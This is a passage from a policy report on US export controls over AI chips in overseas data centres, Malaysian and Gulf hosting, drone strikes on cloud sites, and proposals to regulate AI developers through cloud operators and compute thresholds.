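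The US claim to jurisdiction rests on the chips, because none of these companies is American and the data centre is not in the United States. Nvidia designs the H100 in California, and a Taiwanese company makes it, partly with American software and equipment. Under the "foreign direct product rule", American export law can apply to goods made abroad with American technology, and it continues to apply when they change hands. Foreign-made products are often exempt from US re-export rules if controlled American parts make up only a small share of their value, but BIS allows no such exception here. The operator therefore cannot avoid the requirement by buying its servers from a Taiwanese assembler.

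The rule seems to leave a gap for chips inside the United States. A sale from Nvidia to a data centre in Texas is not an export, and BIS describes the new restrictions as covering "overseas data centers". The Singapore subsidiary might therefore be able to rent the same chips in Texas without anyone needing a licence under this rule. American authorities can at least inspect and question an operator in Texas directly.

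### BIS's authority to act without Congress

Since 2009, BIS had held that providing computing power was not an export. The Remote Access Security Act would bring remote access under the Export Control Reform Act of 2018. The House passed it by 369 votes to 22 on 12 January 2026, but the Senate had not passed it when BIS acted. The Cloud Security Act, introduced in June, relies on voluntary reporting, which might give officials more information but would not in itself let them stop a rental.

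Without a law covering the service, BIS regulated the chips instead. Sending chips to a data centre that will give a Chinese engineer remote access requires a licence, but her login does not. The 2018 act clearly covers exports, re-exports and in-country transfers of goods, and BIS has long restricted goods because of what the buyer would do with them, such as building missiles. The 2009 opinion can therefore still be correct about cloud services in general. Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* similarly describes the rule as narrowing BIS's earlier position, not completely reversing it.

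That argument is strong for a new shipment but weaker for chips already in Johor. For those, BIS has to show an in-country transfer, which requires a change of use or user. If an operator bought chips to serve Malaysian banks and now rents them to a Chinese AI company, the use has arguably changed. But an operator that has always rented chips to anyone who paid could reply that its use hasn't changed.

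BIS's position is weakest on leases that began before the rule, since neither the user nor the use has changed. The wording of the deadline may reflect this. Operators who miss it will "face future export restrictions", which sounds more like a warning about their next chip order than a claim that continuing the lease is illegal.

Critics can also ask why the House voted to give BIS a power it supposedly had already. Courts usually give little weight to bills that have not become law, because legislators may only have wanted to remove doubt. Another complaint is that BIS did not write the rule. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), whose title uses the Trump administration's term for AI, credits the Treasury and the National Security Council. Stan (2026), in *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips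 in overseas data centres*, quotes a fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations who had never seen a BIS rule that BIS did not write. This is probably a minor legal weakness, because Commerce issued the rule in its own name.

A court may never settle these questions. The 2018 act exempts export controls from most of the ordinary procedure for challenging regulations, so a company would probably have to show that BIS had violated the Constitution or clearly exceeded its powers. Companies might also hesitate to sue BIS because it decides whether they get more chips.

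### How an operator learns who its customer is

BIS requires data centres and chip exporters to carry out "robust due diligence" on their customers, including checks for any direct or indirect ownership or control from China and the other listed countries. BIS had already introduced a more limited requirement in its January 2026 policy on chip sales to China, set out in the Federal Register, under which a buyer must screen its own customers to prevent unauthorised remote access.

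An operator would normally start with the customer's entry in the company registry, then ask who owns each shareholder until it reached a person or a listed company. This works for an ordinary subsidiary, but less well if a shareholder is a shell company in a place with no public record of owners, or if someone holds the shares on another person's behalf. The operator can demand a signed declaration, but has no power to search the customer's files.

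The tenant may also be renting on behalf of somebody else. *Malaysia to put data centres on alert over US-blacklisted firms* (Tan, 2026) cites a New York Times report that Speedmatrix, a Malaysian company, ran Nvidia chips for Alibaba at a data centre in Johor belonging to the Malaysian group YTL. Speedmatrix belongs to Megaspeed in Singapore, so even a full list of Speedmatrix's owners might not have led YTL to Alibaba. An operator has to ask who will use the chips as well as who owns the tenant.

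BIS's broad definition of knowledge makes it risky to ignore warning signs. An operator should ask questions if a new company with no products wants 1,000 chips and pays from a Chinese bank account. But a careful operator that receives convincing but false documents may not have the knowledge the rule requires.

The test is where the company or its ultimate parent has its headquarters, so a Chinese start-up that really moves its head office to Singapore, as the AI company Manus did in 2025, might legally stop counting as Chinese. BIS would presumably look closely at a head office with only a few employees.

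#### Splitting a rental

A customer could also split its rental among several operators. Seven hundred H100s have a TPP of about 11.1 million, so a Chinese company could rent that many from each of five unrelated operators and have 3,500 chips without any operator reaching the limit. BIS adds up the compute in "linked data centers", which Morrison Foerster describes as sites networked to share resources, balance workloads and replicate data as a unified whole. This should stop one operator from avoiding the limit by dividing a large cluster between two buildings. It is less clear whether five competitors' data centers become "linked" when a customer connects the machines with its own software, and the operators may not know that the customer is renting from the others.

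Five separate clusters are good enough for answering users' requests or running small experiments, but training one large model across them is much harder than training it in one place.

The rule is also unclear about how to treat several Chinese customers at one site. BIS refers in one passage to compute for "an entity" and in others to compute for "companies". If the limit applies to each customer separately, an operator could serve ten customers with 700 chips each. If BIS adds the customers' chips together, as the word "aggregate" suggests, the operator would exceed the limit with its second customer. Morrison Foerster advises companies to comment to BIS on the limit and on how sites are added up.

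It is hard to check whether a customer qualifies for the exemption for recommender systems, because the same chips can train a chatbot. An operator can see how much power a customer's servers draw and how much data goes in and out, but neither reliably shows which kind of model is running. The operator would have to inspect the customer's software, which few customers would accept, or rely on what the customer says.

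### What BIS can do to a foreign operator

BIS's main power over a foreign operator is to stop it from getting more chips. In the five named countries, any operator without an American parent now needs BIS's approval for every shipment, so BIS can ask about the operator's existing tenants whenever it orders more chips.

A stronger measure is the Entity List. On 24 November BIS announced that it was adding seven companies linked to Megaspeed, including Apex, a Singapore subsidiary of Alibaba. Suppliers now need a licence to send them anything covered by US export rules, and BIS will review applications with a presumption of denial, according to Bot Mutiny's *Commerce Adds Megaspeed and Six Other Companies to Entity List* (2026). The licence requirement covers spare parts and much software as well as chips. BIS cited a "significant risk" of diversion but did not find that the companies had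 diverted anything. Alibaba says Apex "never diverted" restricted chips and that it will fight the listing, according to Stanciuc's *US blacklists Alibaba’s Singapore unit Apex over its Megaspeed ties* (2026).

The listing came too soon to test the new rule, but it shows how long enforcement can take. BIS opened its investigation of Megaspeed in 2024 and asked Nvidia for sales records in May 2025. The next month, American and Singaporean officials inspected a site and interviewed Megaspeed's chief executive, and Nvidia put the company on its internal "no-sell" list. This chronology comes from ChinaTechNews' *U.S. Adds Alibaba-Linked Firm and Megaspeed Entities to Export Blacklist* (2026). BIS's listing came about 17 months after the inspection, long enough to train several models and much later than Nvidia's own refusal to sell.

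The listing will not disable the chips Megaspeed already has. A listed operator would decline gradually, because servers need replacement parts and software updates, and most operators want newer chips within a few years. BIS therefore has the most influence over a company that plans to expand. An operator content to run its existing chips until they wear out has much less to lose, at least if it has no business in the United States.

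BIS also says it will watch for host governments that tolerate evasion, and could respond with import restrictions, new licence requirements or a lower status in the export control system.

### Malaysia's response and the early effects

Malaysia cooperated quickly. On 18 November its trade minister, Johari Abdul Ghani, said that data centres should comply with the American rule, as reported in AsiaOne's *Malaysia says data centres must comply with US AI chip rules* (2026). He also asked Washington to clarify the requirements and planned to notify all 117 approved data-centre projects once it did, according to Malaysiakini's *Malaysia seeks US clarification on AI chip restrictions, probes alleged re-exports* (2026).

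After the Megaspeed listing, the government went further and said it would advise operators not to host the seven companies, lease them space or provide them services. Tan reports that the trade ministry also said BIS's list had wrongly placed one of Megaspeed's Indonesian subsidiaries in Malaysia. If the ministry is right, even BIS had trouble identifying the companies it was investigating.

Malaysia may soon be able to collect better information itself. Days before the rule came out, it was considering a law that would let its government monitor data centres and their use of high-performance chips (AsiaOne's *Malaysia weighs law to monitor data centre operations, chips use* (2026)). These records would be very useful to American officials, but Malaysia would decide whether to share them.

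Prime Minister Anwar Ibrahim told parliament on 1 December that Malaysia would accept American conditions on American companies but would not agree to keep out investors from China or elsewhere, according to The Straits Times' *Malaysia agrees to US chip export rule for American firms* (2026). Under the condition he described, chips made in Malaysia by American companies could be exported only to the United States. BIS's summary of the rule does not include that requirement, so he may have been referring to wider trade talks. The rule does not forbid Chinese investment either, but Anwar cannot guarantee that Chinese companies investing in Malaysia will get Nvidia chips.

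Malaysia has reason to avoid choosing between Washington and Beijing. Beijing had already objected to such American pressure before the rule. Data centres and cloud computing accounted for RM123.5 billion (S$38.9 billion), or 35%, of all investment approved in Malaysia in the first nine months of 2026. Across all industries, the United States was the largest foreign investor, with about RM60 billion, while China and Singapore each contributed about RM38 billion.

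Funding for new projects seems to have become harder to get. Bankers said that about half of the financing deals for planned Malaysian data centres had been halted (Teoh, 2026, *Malaysia says it is working with S'pore, US to curb chip smuggling*). That was on 13 November, so the smuggling investigation and the expectation of new controls caused the halts, not the rule itself. A property consultant in Johor later said that investors had become more selective and that projects dependent on Chinese customers could struggle to get funding.

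Mustaffa (2026), in *‘Sudden chill amid a boom’*, reports that a former manager of a Malaysian data-centre project predicted that up to half of the future capacity under contract in South-east Asia "may not happen". He said some operators had reserved large amounts of electricity in advance, half of it for Chinese clients. Some of the capacity he expects to disappear may therefore have been speculative anyway. These are estimates from a few people in the first weeks, and existing leases can continue until February without a licence.

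American companies may gain from any retreat. Google can bring chips into Malaysia without a licence if it stays below the limit for Chinese customers, while a Malaysian competitor has to apply for one even if all its customers are Malaysian. The rule could therefore leave more of Malaysia's data centres owned by American companies, which would give the US government a second way to influence the data centres, through their parent companies.

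## American chips in the Gulf and what the host gains

The United Arab Emirates (UAE) and Saudi Arabia have more to bargain with than Malaysia. They can pay for data centres themselves, they have plenty of energy, and each has a state-backed AI company, G42 in the UAE and Humain in Saudi Arabia. If hosting gives a government power over AI developers, that power should be visible in these two countries.

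### The sites and their users

The American and Emirati governments announced the UAE–US AI Campus in Abu Dhabi during President Trump's visit in May 2025, with a planned capacity of 5 gigawatts. Its first part, Stargate UAE, is a 1-gigawatt cluster that G42 is building for OpenAI. It will cost about $30 billion, according to The Straits Times' *UAE revises AI data center plan after Iranian attacks, sources say* (2026). OpenAI's *Introducing Stargate UAE* gave 2026 as the date for the first 200 megawatts. By early December, G42's subsidiary Khazna had finished the two buildings for this phase and was starting to test the equipment before putting it into service, Telecompaper's *G42 reaches key construction milestones at UAE-US AI campus* reports.

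G42 pays for the data centre's buildings, but two American companies, OpenAI and the cloud company Oracle, will operate it, according to IEEE ComSoc's *OpenAI partners with G42 to build giant data center*. G42 is closely tied to the UAE government because Sheikh Tahnoon bin Zayed Al Nahyan, who controls the company, is the country's national security adviser and the president's brother.

Humain belongs to Saudi Arabia's sovereign wealth fund. It plans more than 6 gigawatts of capacity and was seeking an initial $2.5 billion from investors in September 2026, according to the Saudi newspaper Al-Eqtisadiah. In October it expanded its deal with Nvidia by 84 megawatts, including 50 for an unnamed American customer (The National's *Saudi Arabia's Humain expands Nvidia deal with 84MW AI computing plan* (2026)).

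The American and Emirati governments have not published how they will divide the Abu Dhabi campus between American and local users. Reuters reported in May 2025 that a draft agreement would let the UAE import 500,000 of Nvidia's best chips a year, with a fifth going to G42 and the rest to American companies. UAE Preferred, a promotional website, describes Stargate UAE as dedicated to US companies. Oracle's chairman, Larry Ellison, said Stargate UAE could connect every Emirati government agency and business to the most advanced models. Both descriptions could be true if Emiratis use the site as customers of OpenAI and Oracle.

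### Chips with an expiry date

In November 2025 the Commerce Department let G42 and Humain each buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 GB300s, according to the US Commerce Department's *Statement on UAE and Saudi Chip Exports*. A rack of 72 draws roughly 140 kilowatts, so either company's allowance would use about

**35,000 chips ÷ 72 chips per rack × 140 kilowatts per rack ≈ 68 megawatts**

or a third of Stargate UAE's first phase. The reported 500,000 chips a year would draw nearly a gigawatt. At that rate the UAE could fill Stargate in about a year and the whole campus in a little over five.

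BIS went much further for the UAE in July 2026. The Federal Register's *Enhanced Favorable Treatment for the United Arab Emirates* (2026) lets some recipients there import advanced chips without a licence and sets no limit on the number. These recipients are the country's government agencies, G42, its subsidiary Core42, and eight American companies, including OpenAI, Oracle and Microsoft. Other companies in the UAE, even state-owned ones, must get a licence or ask BIS to add them to the list.

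The UAE is the only country in its new export-control group that does not belong to the multilateral export control regimes (Freifeld, 2026, *US makes it easier to export Nvidia AI chips and military equipment*). Saudi Arabia is not in the group, so Humain still needs export licences.

The American companies' approval has no end date, but G42 and Core42's expires on 6 April 2027. BIS says the two must "become U.S. companies" by then or apply again, but it does not define the phrase. Bloomberg reported in September that G42's executives had held exploratory talks about selling a majority stake to American companies, and might instead set up a new vehicle in the United States. They had made no final decision, according to TNW's *G42 gave up Huawei, then let Washington watch its data centres*.

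Such a sale would change the legal position of the machines without moving them. The UAE, which would have provided the land, electricity and much of the money, could still send police into the buildings. But an American G42 would be subject to US law under the nationality principle, as well as to the export rules attached to its chips, and US courts could order it to hand over data it controls in Abu Dhabi.

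### What the United States asked for in return

Only some of the conditions are public:

| Condition | What is published | What comes from officials' remarks or press reports |
|---|---|---|
| Number of chips | The 2025 limit of 35,000 for each company | 500,000 a year for the UAE as a whole |
| Who may receive chips | The July 2026 list of approved recipients in the UAE | The division between G42 and American companies |
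| Security and reporting | The fact that requirements exist | Parts of G42's compliance system |
| Ties with China | General rules on Chinese-owned customers and banned uses | An Emirati promise to cut AI ties with China |
| Investment in return | The UAE's commitment to invest in American Stargate sites | Total pledges of $1.4 trillion across the US economy |

The Commerce Department has approved G42's compliance system, the Regulated Technology Environment, according to Oneindia's *UAE G42 Receives US Approval For Advanced AI Chips*. Jacob Helberg, a senior State Department official, told Congress in February 2026 that G42 had also agreed to build a "common operating picture". This would let American officials check that nobody was using G42's clusters in breach of export rules.

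Two months later, according to Bloomberg Government's *US, UAE to ‘Deepen’ AI Export Controls Talks After Joint Meeting* (2026), the State Department said only that G42 and its partners were "exploring" the idea. TNW's headline that G42 is already letting Washington watch its data centres therefore seems premature. If the system works as Helberg described, it will give a foreign government continuous information about a data centre that the host would normally have to inspect for itself. BIS also keeps an export control officer in the UAE, with the Emirati government's consent.

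The limits on users are clearer. BIS's restrictions on dangerous uses and users still apply after its July approval, and its November rule on Chinese-owned customers applies worldwide. G42 would therefore need a licence to rent a large amount of compute to a Chinese company. It can probably rent to an Emirati hospital without one, since BIS has not usually treated a cloud customer as receiving the chips.

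American suspicion of G42 predates the campus. The Financial Times reported in October 2025 that, according to a 2022 US intelligence assessment, G42 had passed technology to Huawei that helped improve Chinese air-to-air missiles. G42 called the allegation "false and defamatory", according to Il Foglio's *Trump lifts the ban on chip exports to the UAE* (2026). By April 2024 the company had removed its Huawei equipment, and Microsoft invested $1.5 billion in it, took a seat on its board and gained the right to audit how G42 used its technology.

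Some Democrats think the administration has since given away too much. They point out that a company linked to Sheikh Tahnoon bought 49% of World Liberty Financial, a Trump family cryptocurrency business, months before the chip approvals. Helberg denied that the purchase had bought access, and there has been no finding of wrongdoing. Still, G42 has reason to worry about a less friendly future administration, because BIS can amend its list without a vote in Congress.

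### What the UAE could do to the site

The UAE could stop work at the campus by cutting the electricity, withdrawing permits, refusing visas to OpenAI's engineers or sending in the police. Cutting the power is quick. When a drone set fire to an Amazon data centre in March 2026, local authorities switched off its power to contain the fire, according to The Network DNA (2026). Taxes and planning delays are slower, but they could matter to a company that still has 800 megawatts to build.

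Electricity is also expensive for the host to provide. *UAE's AI power advantage faces its biggest test yet* (Zanon, 2026) estimates that the campus at full capacity could use power equal to a quarter of the UAE's current demand. The first 200 megawatts would take about 1%. If the government builds power stations for the rest, it will want the chips to arrive, which gives it a reason not to quarrel with the supplier.

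#### Seizing the machines

The economist Raymond Vernon argued in 1971 that foreign oil and mining companies lose bargaining power once they have built something they cannot move. Over the following decade, Gulf governments took control of much of their foreign-run oil industry. The UAE could in principle take control of Stargate in the same way. The first phase would hold about 100,000 GB300s if it were filled with them, more than 40 times as many chips as Indosat's cluster in Jakarta.

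The chips would keep working after their operator left. Abu Dhabi has its own AI developers, including the institute that makes the Falcon models, and they could also download Kimi K3. They would need to get past the operator's access controls and might have to reinstall much of the software, but they could probably use a seized site to answer users' requests for years.

It would be less useful for staying near the frontier, because developers keep moving to newer and larger clusters. It would also need spare parts. When Meta trained Llama 3 on 16,384 H100s, it recorded 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days and attributed about 78% of them to confirmed or suspected hardware faults. The UAE could not easily find another supplier either. G42's other chip partners include AMD, Qualcomm and Cerebras, which are also American, and buying from Huawei would break its promises about China.

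Another difference from oil is that foreign companies had paid for most of the wells and refineries that Gulf states took over, whereas G42 is paying for these buildings. An American refusal to deliver chips could leave G42 with expensive, half-empty halls.

#### Copying the weights

A host that wanted OpenAI's technology might do better to copy it quietly. To answer prompts in Abu Dhabi, OpenAI has to load a model's weights onto machines there. Copying the weights would be quick, and the UAE could run the copy on chips it already had.

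Encryption and confidential computing should make it difficult to steal model weights, even for someone who can enter the building. But a government can question staff, open servers and keep trying for months. OpenAI's surest protection is to keep its most sensitive weights out of the UAE, which would also reduce what Emirati users gain from hosting the site. A stolen model would lose much of its value as newer ones came out, though one that was good at finding software flaws could be used to do harm well before then.

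#### The evidence so far

There is no public evidence that a Gulf government has seized AI chips or copied a developer's weights. The closest case is the reported assessment of G42, which concerns an alleged transfer to China that the company denies.

The evidence of the supplier's power is stronger. G42 had to wait six months after the campus was announced for its licence for 35,000 chips. To keep chips coming, it removed Huawei equipment and accepted American audits, and it is now reportedly considering selling control. Lutnick's order in June also showed that the United States could cut off hosted models abroad. Washington has not yet tried to stop deliveries to a Gulf site that American developers depend on. Doing so would be harder once OpenAI was running part of its service from Abu Dhabi, so the UAE's influence may grow as the campus expands.

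The UAE has also gained a lot. The Biden administration's diffusion rule would have capped its chip imports. Minority staff of the Senate Banking Committee cite an estimate that the rule's repeal let the UAE receive three or four times as many chips. In the July rule, BIS justified the UAE's better treatment by citing its role in the war with Iran, its trade and its investments of over $1 trillion in the United States. Very little of that leverage came from hosting data centres. A poorer country with the same number of servers, or one less useful to Washington militarily, probably could not have got the same terms.

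### Drone strikes on Amazon's data centres

In early March 2026, soon after the United States and Israel began striking Iran, Iranian drones hit two AWS data centres in the UAE. A third strike landed near another in Bahrain and damaged it. AWS said that the strikes damaged the buildings and disrupted their power, and that in some cases water used to fight the fires did further damage (Fortune, 2026). Businesses, banks and government bodies had trouble with services that relied on the sites, according to The National's *Drone strikes damage Amazon data centres in UAE and Bahrain, disrupting services* (2026).

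AWS customers in the UAE and Bahrain permanently lost data, according to Markovic (2026), in *Iranian strikes on AWS facilities left customer data beyond recovery*. AWS divides each region into availability zones, groups of data centres meant to fail independently. On 15 September it said it could not restore resources and data held only in one of its three UAE zones. Its Bahrain region was effectively offline, with damage in several zones, according to Haranas (2026), in *AWS ‘Unable To Restore’ Data Centers Hit By Iran Strikes*. Most customers had restarted in other regions, using backups or data they could still copy.

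Iran's Revolutionary Guards said they had attacked Amazon because it supported the American military. Amazon's buildings were a target because the company is American, and their location put them within Iran's range. Iran had no legal authority over the servers and no way to log in to them, but its attack stopped them more completely than any court order or export control has. Insurance or a contract can settle who pays for such damage, but neither can restore a customer's files if the only copy is destroyed.

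Stargate UAE faces the same danger. In April, Iran's armed forces released a video that named it as a potential target and showed its supposed location on a map. Two people confirmed to Reuters that the site is near Al Dhafra Air Base, which hosts American troops and came under attack during the war. An American majority owner would not make G42 a less attractive target.

The Emirati government is reconsidering the design, according to the sources who spoke to Reuters. The first phase would go ahead with extra protection, but the rest of the 5 gigawatts would probably be spread across the country. Officials were considering air defences and underground buildings, and might put the most sensitive data inside mountains. G42 said work was progressing as planned and the project's details were under continuous review. Spreading out the sites would limit the damage from one attack but make it harder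 to use all the chips for one training run.

Data-residency rules can add to the risk. An AWS customer who had to keep everything in Bahrain could not move to another AWS region, because the country had only one. Ukraine faced this problem shortly before Russia's full-scale invasion in February 2022, and changed its law so that public bodies could move data to clouds abroad. A less drastic option is to keep an encrypted backup in another country and the key at home. The foreign host could still destroy the backup or refuse access to it, but could not easily read it.

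## Regulating AI developers through cloud operators

BIS's November rule requires data centre operators to find out who owns their customers. In *Governing Through the Cloud*, Heim, Fist and colleagues (2024) had proposed a much larger role for operators. They argued that governments should regulate AI developers partly through the companies that rent them compute, much as governments use banks to fight money laundering. Banks check customers' identities, keep records, report suspicious payments and can freeze accounts. Regulators would have few operators to deal with, because far fewer companies can host the training of a leading AI model than can run a bank.

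An operator would have four roles:

- Security: protecting weights and training data from theft.
- Record keeping: noting who used which chips, and for how long.
- Verification: checking customers' identities, and whether they use the machines as they told the regulator they would.
- Enforcement: refusing compute to a customer that breaks the rules, or cutting it off.

Suppose the law requires developers to notify the government before any very large training run. A customer rents 40,000 chips and declares that it is training many small models, which need no notice. If all the chips then exchange data constantly for three months, as they would when training one large model, the cloud operator can ask for an explanation, report the customer or suspend the job. Heim and colleagues meant this oversight to supplement direct rules on developers and to apply only to the largest customers. They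 did not consider it ready to put into law.

### What an operator can see

| Information | Examples | What it shows | Can the customer hide it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Customer details | Name, bank account, IP addresses | Who is renting, if the details are genuine | Yes, with false documents |
| Billing records | Type and number of chips, hours of use | The most computing the customer could have done | Hardly |
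| Cluster measurements | Power use, traffic between servers | Whether the chips are working together, and roughly on what kind of job | Partly, by running the job less efficiently |
| Server measurements | How busy each chip and its memory are | A closer estimate of the computing done | Partly, at a similar cost |
| Code and data | The program, the training data | What the customer is training, and on what | Operators do not normally look |

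Operators already collect most of this, apart from the code and data, to bill customers and keep the machines working. Training a large model also leaves a recognisable pattern. Thousands of chips stay busy at a fairly constant rate for weeks and exchange data in regular bursts, with little traffic to the outside world.

In experiments that Heim and colleagues cite, researchers trained software on measurements from over 3,000 jobs on an MIT cluster to recognise types of AI model. It told ten types apart with 95% accuracy. But researchers in this field mostly ran the jobs themselves, on few kinds of hardware, so the software might do worse on a commercial cloud. Even 95% accuracy may be too low, because an operator with 200 large jobs would misjudge about ten, and each mistake could mean reporting an innocent customer or missing a guilty one.

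Counting the computing is easier than classifying it:

**operations = chips × peak operations per second × utilisation × seconds**

Utilisation is the share of its peak speed that a chip reaches in practice. An H100 can do about 989 trillion 16-bit operations per second. At 34% utilisation, it completes about 2.6 × 10²¹ operations in 90 days. A run of 10²⁶ operations, a common threshold in AI regulation, would therefore need about 38,000 H100s for 90 days. (Heim and colleagues say around 60,000, but by this formula 60,000 would do about 1.6 × 10²⁶ operations.) An operator can estimate how much computation a customer used from its invoices alone. The result is an upper limit, because the customer may have left chips idle or divided them among several models.

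A cloud operator usually cannot tell whether the training data included the genomes of dangerous viruses, whether the developer ran a safety test or what the finished model can do, because those facts are in code and data that its contracts normally forbid it to read. Confidential computing might one day let a customer prove that it had run a particular test without revealing anything else, but as of 2024 nobody had shown that this worked at commercial scale. The operator's lack of access also limits enforcement. It can close a customer's account, but it usually cannot identify one dangerous model among several on the customer's machines.

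### Why regulate compute

Sastry, Heim and colleagues (2024), in *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, make the broader case for regulating AI through compute. The 19 researchers, some of them then at OpenAI, identify four properties that make compute easier to regulate than the other things a developer needs:

- It is detectable. A large AI data centre needs a lot of power and cooling, and its owner needs permits to build it.
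- It is excludable. Whoever has a chip can stop other people from using it. Nobody can do that with a published algorithm.
- It is quantifiable. Officials can count chips and look up how fast they are.
- Few companies produce it. Nvidia had over 90% of the market for data-centre graphics chips, the Taiwanese company TSMC made most of the world's advanced AI chips, and only the Dutch company ASML made the machines that TSMC needed to produce them.

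Sastry and colleagues rate compute "high" on all four properties, but do not rate data, algorithms or skilled people high on any of them. A trained model is hard to detect and measure, especially once its weights have spread. They therefore think regulators cannot rely only on rules about how people use models, and should also act during training.

The properties are real, but their use to a government is limited. A satellite picture can reveal a data centre but not the models inside, as Sastry and colleagues acknowledge. Officials can also measure the number of calculations a developer runs much more easily than the abilities of the resulting model.

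### What governments adopted and dropped

The United States came close to adopting part of the proposal. President Biden's executive order of October 2023 told developers to report models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, and companies to report any cluster capable of more than 10²⁰ operations per second, roughly 100,000 H100s. American cloud companies were to report foreign customers who trained large models. In January 2024, the Commerce Department proposed rules for this that would also have made cloud companies verify the identity of every foreign customer.

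Heim and colleagues wanted a narrower identity check that covered only the biggest users but included Americans, since a domestic developer could also build a dangerous model. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, before Commerce had finalized its rules.

California's legislature passed a stronger version, SB 1047, in 2024. It would have required cloud operators to identify customers who rented enough compute to train a model covered by the bill, and to be able to shut down those customers' machines promptly. Governor Newsom vetoed it. The law he signed a year later, SB 53, uses the 10²⁶ threshold but puts the duties on developers. The EU's AI Act also puts the duties on developers, with a lower threshold. It presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations, and requires the developer to notify the European Commission.

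Legislators have therefore kept the compute thresholds but left cloud operators out of safety regulation. Checks by operators have advanced further in export control, where BIS mainly wants to know who the customer is, not whether its model is safe.

### Whose companies run the data centres

A government can use an operator in this way only if it has authority over that operator. Richardson and colleagues tried to estimate how many data centres abroad each government could regulate through its country's companies. In 2024 they looked for projects in 193 countries, using the AI search tool Perplexity to find news articles, government announcements and industry reports, which they checked by hand. They found 775 existing and planned projects in 123 countries, worth $360 billion. The number of chips was public for only a few projects, so they used the size of the investment instead.

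| Operator's nationality | Share of projects | Share of investment | Share of AI projects | Share of AI investment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 18% | 48% | 27% | 56% |
| China | 8% | 5% | 6% | 0% |
| The host country, if not China | 10% | 11% | 16% | 19% |
| Another foreign country | 12% | 0% | 1% | 0% |
| Not identified | 53% | 36% | 48% | 25% |

The percentages are rounded. "AI projects" are those the sources described as having AI uses. American companies ran fewer than a fifth of the projects but almost half of them by value, because they tended to run the largest ones.

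Richardson and colleagues combined this result with an estimate that the United States contains 54% of the world's data-centre capacity. Adding 48% of the remaining 46% gives about 76% of global capacity that the US government might reach, on its own territory or through an American operator. They call this an initial estimate.

The biggest gap in the data is the missing operator for 53% of projects, which account for 36% of the investment. The American share of all investment would be 48% if Americans ran none of these projects and 84% if they ran all of them. Where the operator is known, the share is 75%. Chinese projects are probably missing from the data because less information about them is public, which would make the American share look too large. Some of the planned projects may never open. The data end in the third quarter of 2024, before the Gulf deals. Stargate UAE alone, at $30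 billion, would have added 8% to total investment.

The definition of an operator matters too. The researchers' list of American operators includes Equinix, which mostly rents out space and electricity to customers that bring their own servers. Equinix could cut off a customer's power, but it would know much less than Amazon does about what the chips were doing.

The Oxford researchers Hawkins, Lehdonvirta and Wú classify host countries by the chips in their public clouds. They call countries with training chips the "Compute North" and those with only weaker chips the "Compute South". In a later count, they placed 24 of the 33 countries with AI chips in the North. About 160 countries had no AI chips in the clouds they surveyed, and so had no such computing to regulate.

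Together, the two studies suggest that many more countries host training hardware than are home to companies that run it on a large scale. The comparison is loose, because the Oxford team looked at what nine cloud companies offered, while Richardson and colleagues also included supercomputers and unfinished buildings.

### What home states and host states gain

If Congress required American operators to keep records of large training runs, the law could cover their data centres in Frankfurt, Johor and São Paulo. A German law could require the same records from an American operator in Frankfurt, which would have good reason to comply because it has expensive property there. But a developer that disliked the German rule could move its next training run to Johor, perhaps without changing cloud company. The US government would still get the records after the move, but the German government would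 not.

A host state that pays for a data centre hoping to gain control may be disappointed, because the operator's home state could learn about a training run first. Companies from the host country operated data centres that made up only 11% of the investment in the survey, although some of the unidentified operators were probably local too.

Richardson and colleagues advise governments to decide whether avoiding foreign jurisdiction is worth a slower or less capable data centre. They should also ask whether a local project is likely to be finished. Press reports described delays, cancellations or other serious setbacks for 12% of all projects, and for 30% of those in Malaysia. A country that is unlikely to finish a project might do better to spend the money on training workers or developing uses for AI.

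The home state's advantage also has limits. Ordering cloud operators to report European customers to the US government would start another dispute about foreign access to data. It might be milder than the dispute over emails, because the GDPR protects data about people and most of these records would concern companies. Heim and colleagues suggest that operators could instead report a customer from an allied country to that country's government, which would then share some of the information with the United States.

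A bigger danger for the United States is losing customers. If only American operators had to monitor their customers, a developer with something to hide would rent elsewhere, and so might an honest one that did not trust the US government with its trade secrets. The more the United States used its operators to regulate foreigners, the more their 48% share might shrink. Heim and colleagues therefore want common international rules, perhaps with advanced chips reserved for countries that adopt them. That condition would depend on American control over the supply of chips, as BIS's pressure on Malaysia does, so it would work only while other countries could not get good chips elsewhere.

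### Developers with their own data centres

The proposal works best when the operator and the developer are separate companies. Google and Meta train models in their own data centres, and xAI built Colossus for itself, so each would have to keep records on itself and decide whether to report itself. Heim and colleagues would still apply the rules to such companies, but there would be no independent company monitoring the developer, which is what makes the comparison with banks attractive. They also worry about close partnerships, such as those between Microsoft and OpenAI or Amazon and Anthropic, because both partners profit when the developer makes fast progress.

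Partners do not always protect each other. Amazon's researchers found the jailbreak that led to the Fable 5 shutdown, but they found it by prompting the model, as a customer could, not by monitoring Anthropic's use of Amazon's servers.

For developers that own their machines, Heim and colleagues suggest inspections, whistleblower protection, and operating licences that a company could lose for false reporting. Inspections would make location matter more, because American inspectors would need Finland's consent to enter Google's data centre there. Finnish officials would not need that consent, but they would need Google's help to understand what was on the machines.

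Some newer proposals rely on the developer's own records. In September 2026, Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* set out how the company tracks its use of compute. Anthropic also said it planned to bring in evaluators from several outside organisations, with access similar to its own risk-assessment teams'.

*Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, 2026) proposes a way to verify an agreement to slow AI development. Every AI company would log each job it runs, recording the chip-hours, user, model and type of work, and publish how much compute went to each purpose. In the paper's example, research on new capabilities falls from 66% of a company's compute to 20%.

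A log like this records the purpose of each job, which a cloud operator cannot see. But an engineer can easily misstate that purpose, for example by labeling an experiment as safety research. Dean and Larsen concede that the basic version would not withstand determined cheating, but argue that stronger auditing could limit the error to about 6%. If that means 6% of all the company's compute, a developer with a million H100s could still misreport 60,000 of them, more than enough for a run of 10²⁶ operations in 90 days.

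### Capable models below the threshold

A threshold of 10²⁶ operations is useful only if the models that worry regulators exceed it. On 4 December 2026 Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, disclosed that most of the Claude models released that year had not exceeded it. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026) said that even some models that advanced the frontier had not. Outsiders had usually overestimated how much compute the company used. He attributed most of the recent growth in capabilities to better algorithms.

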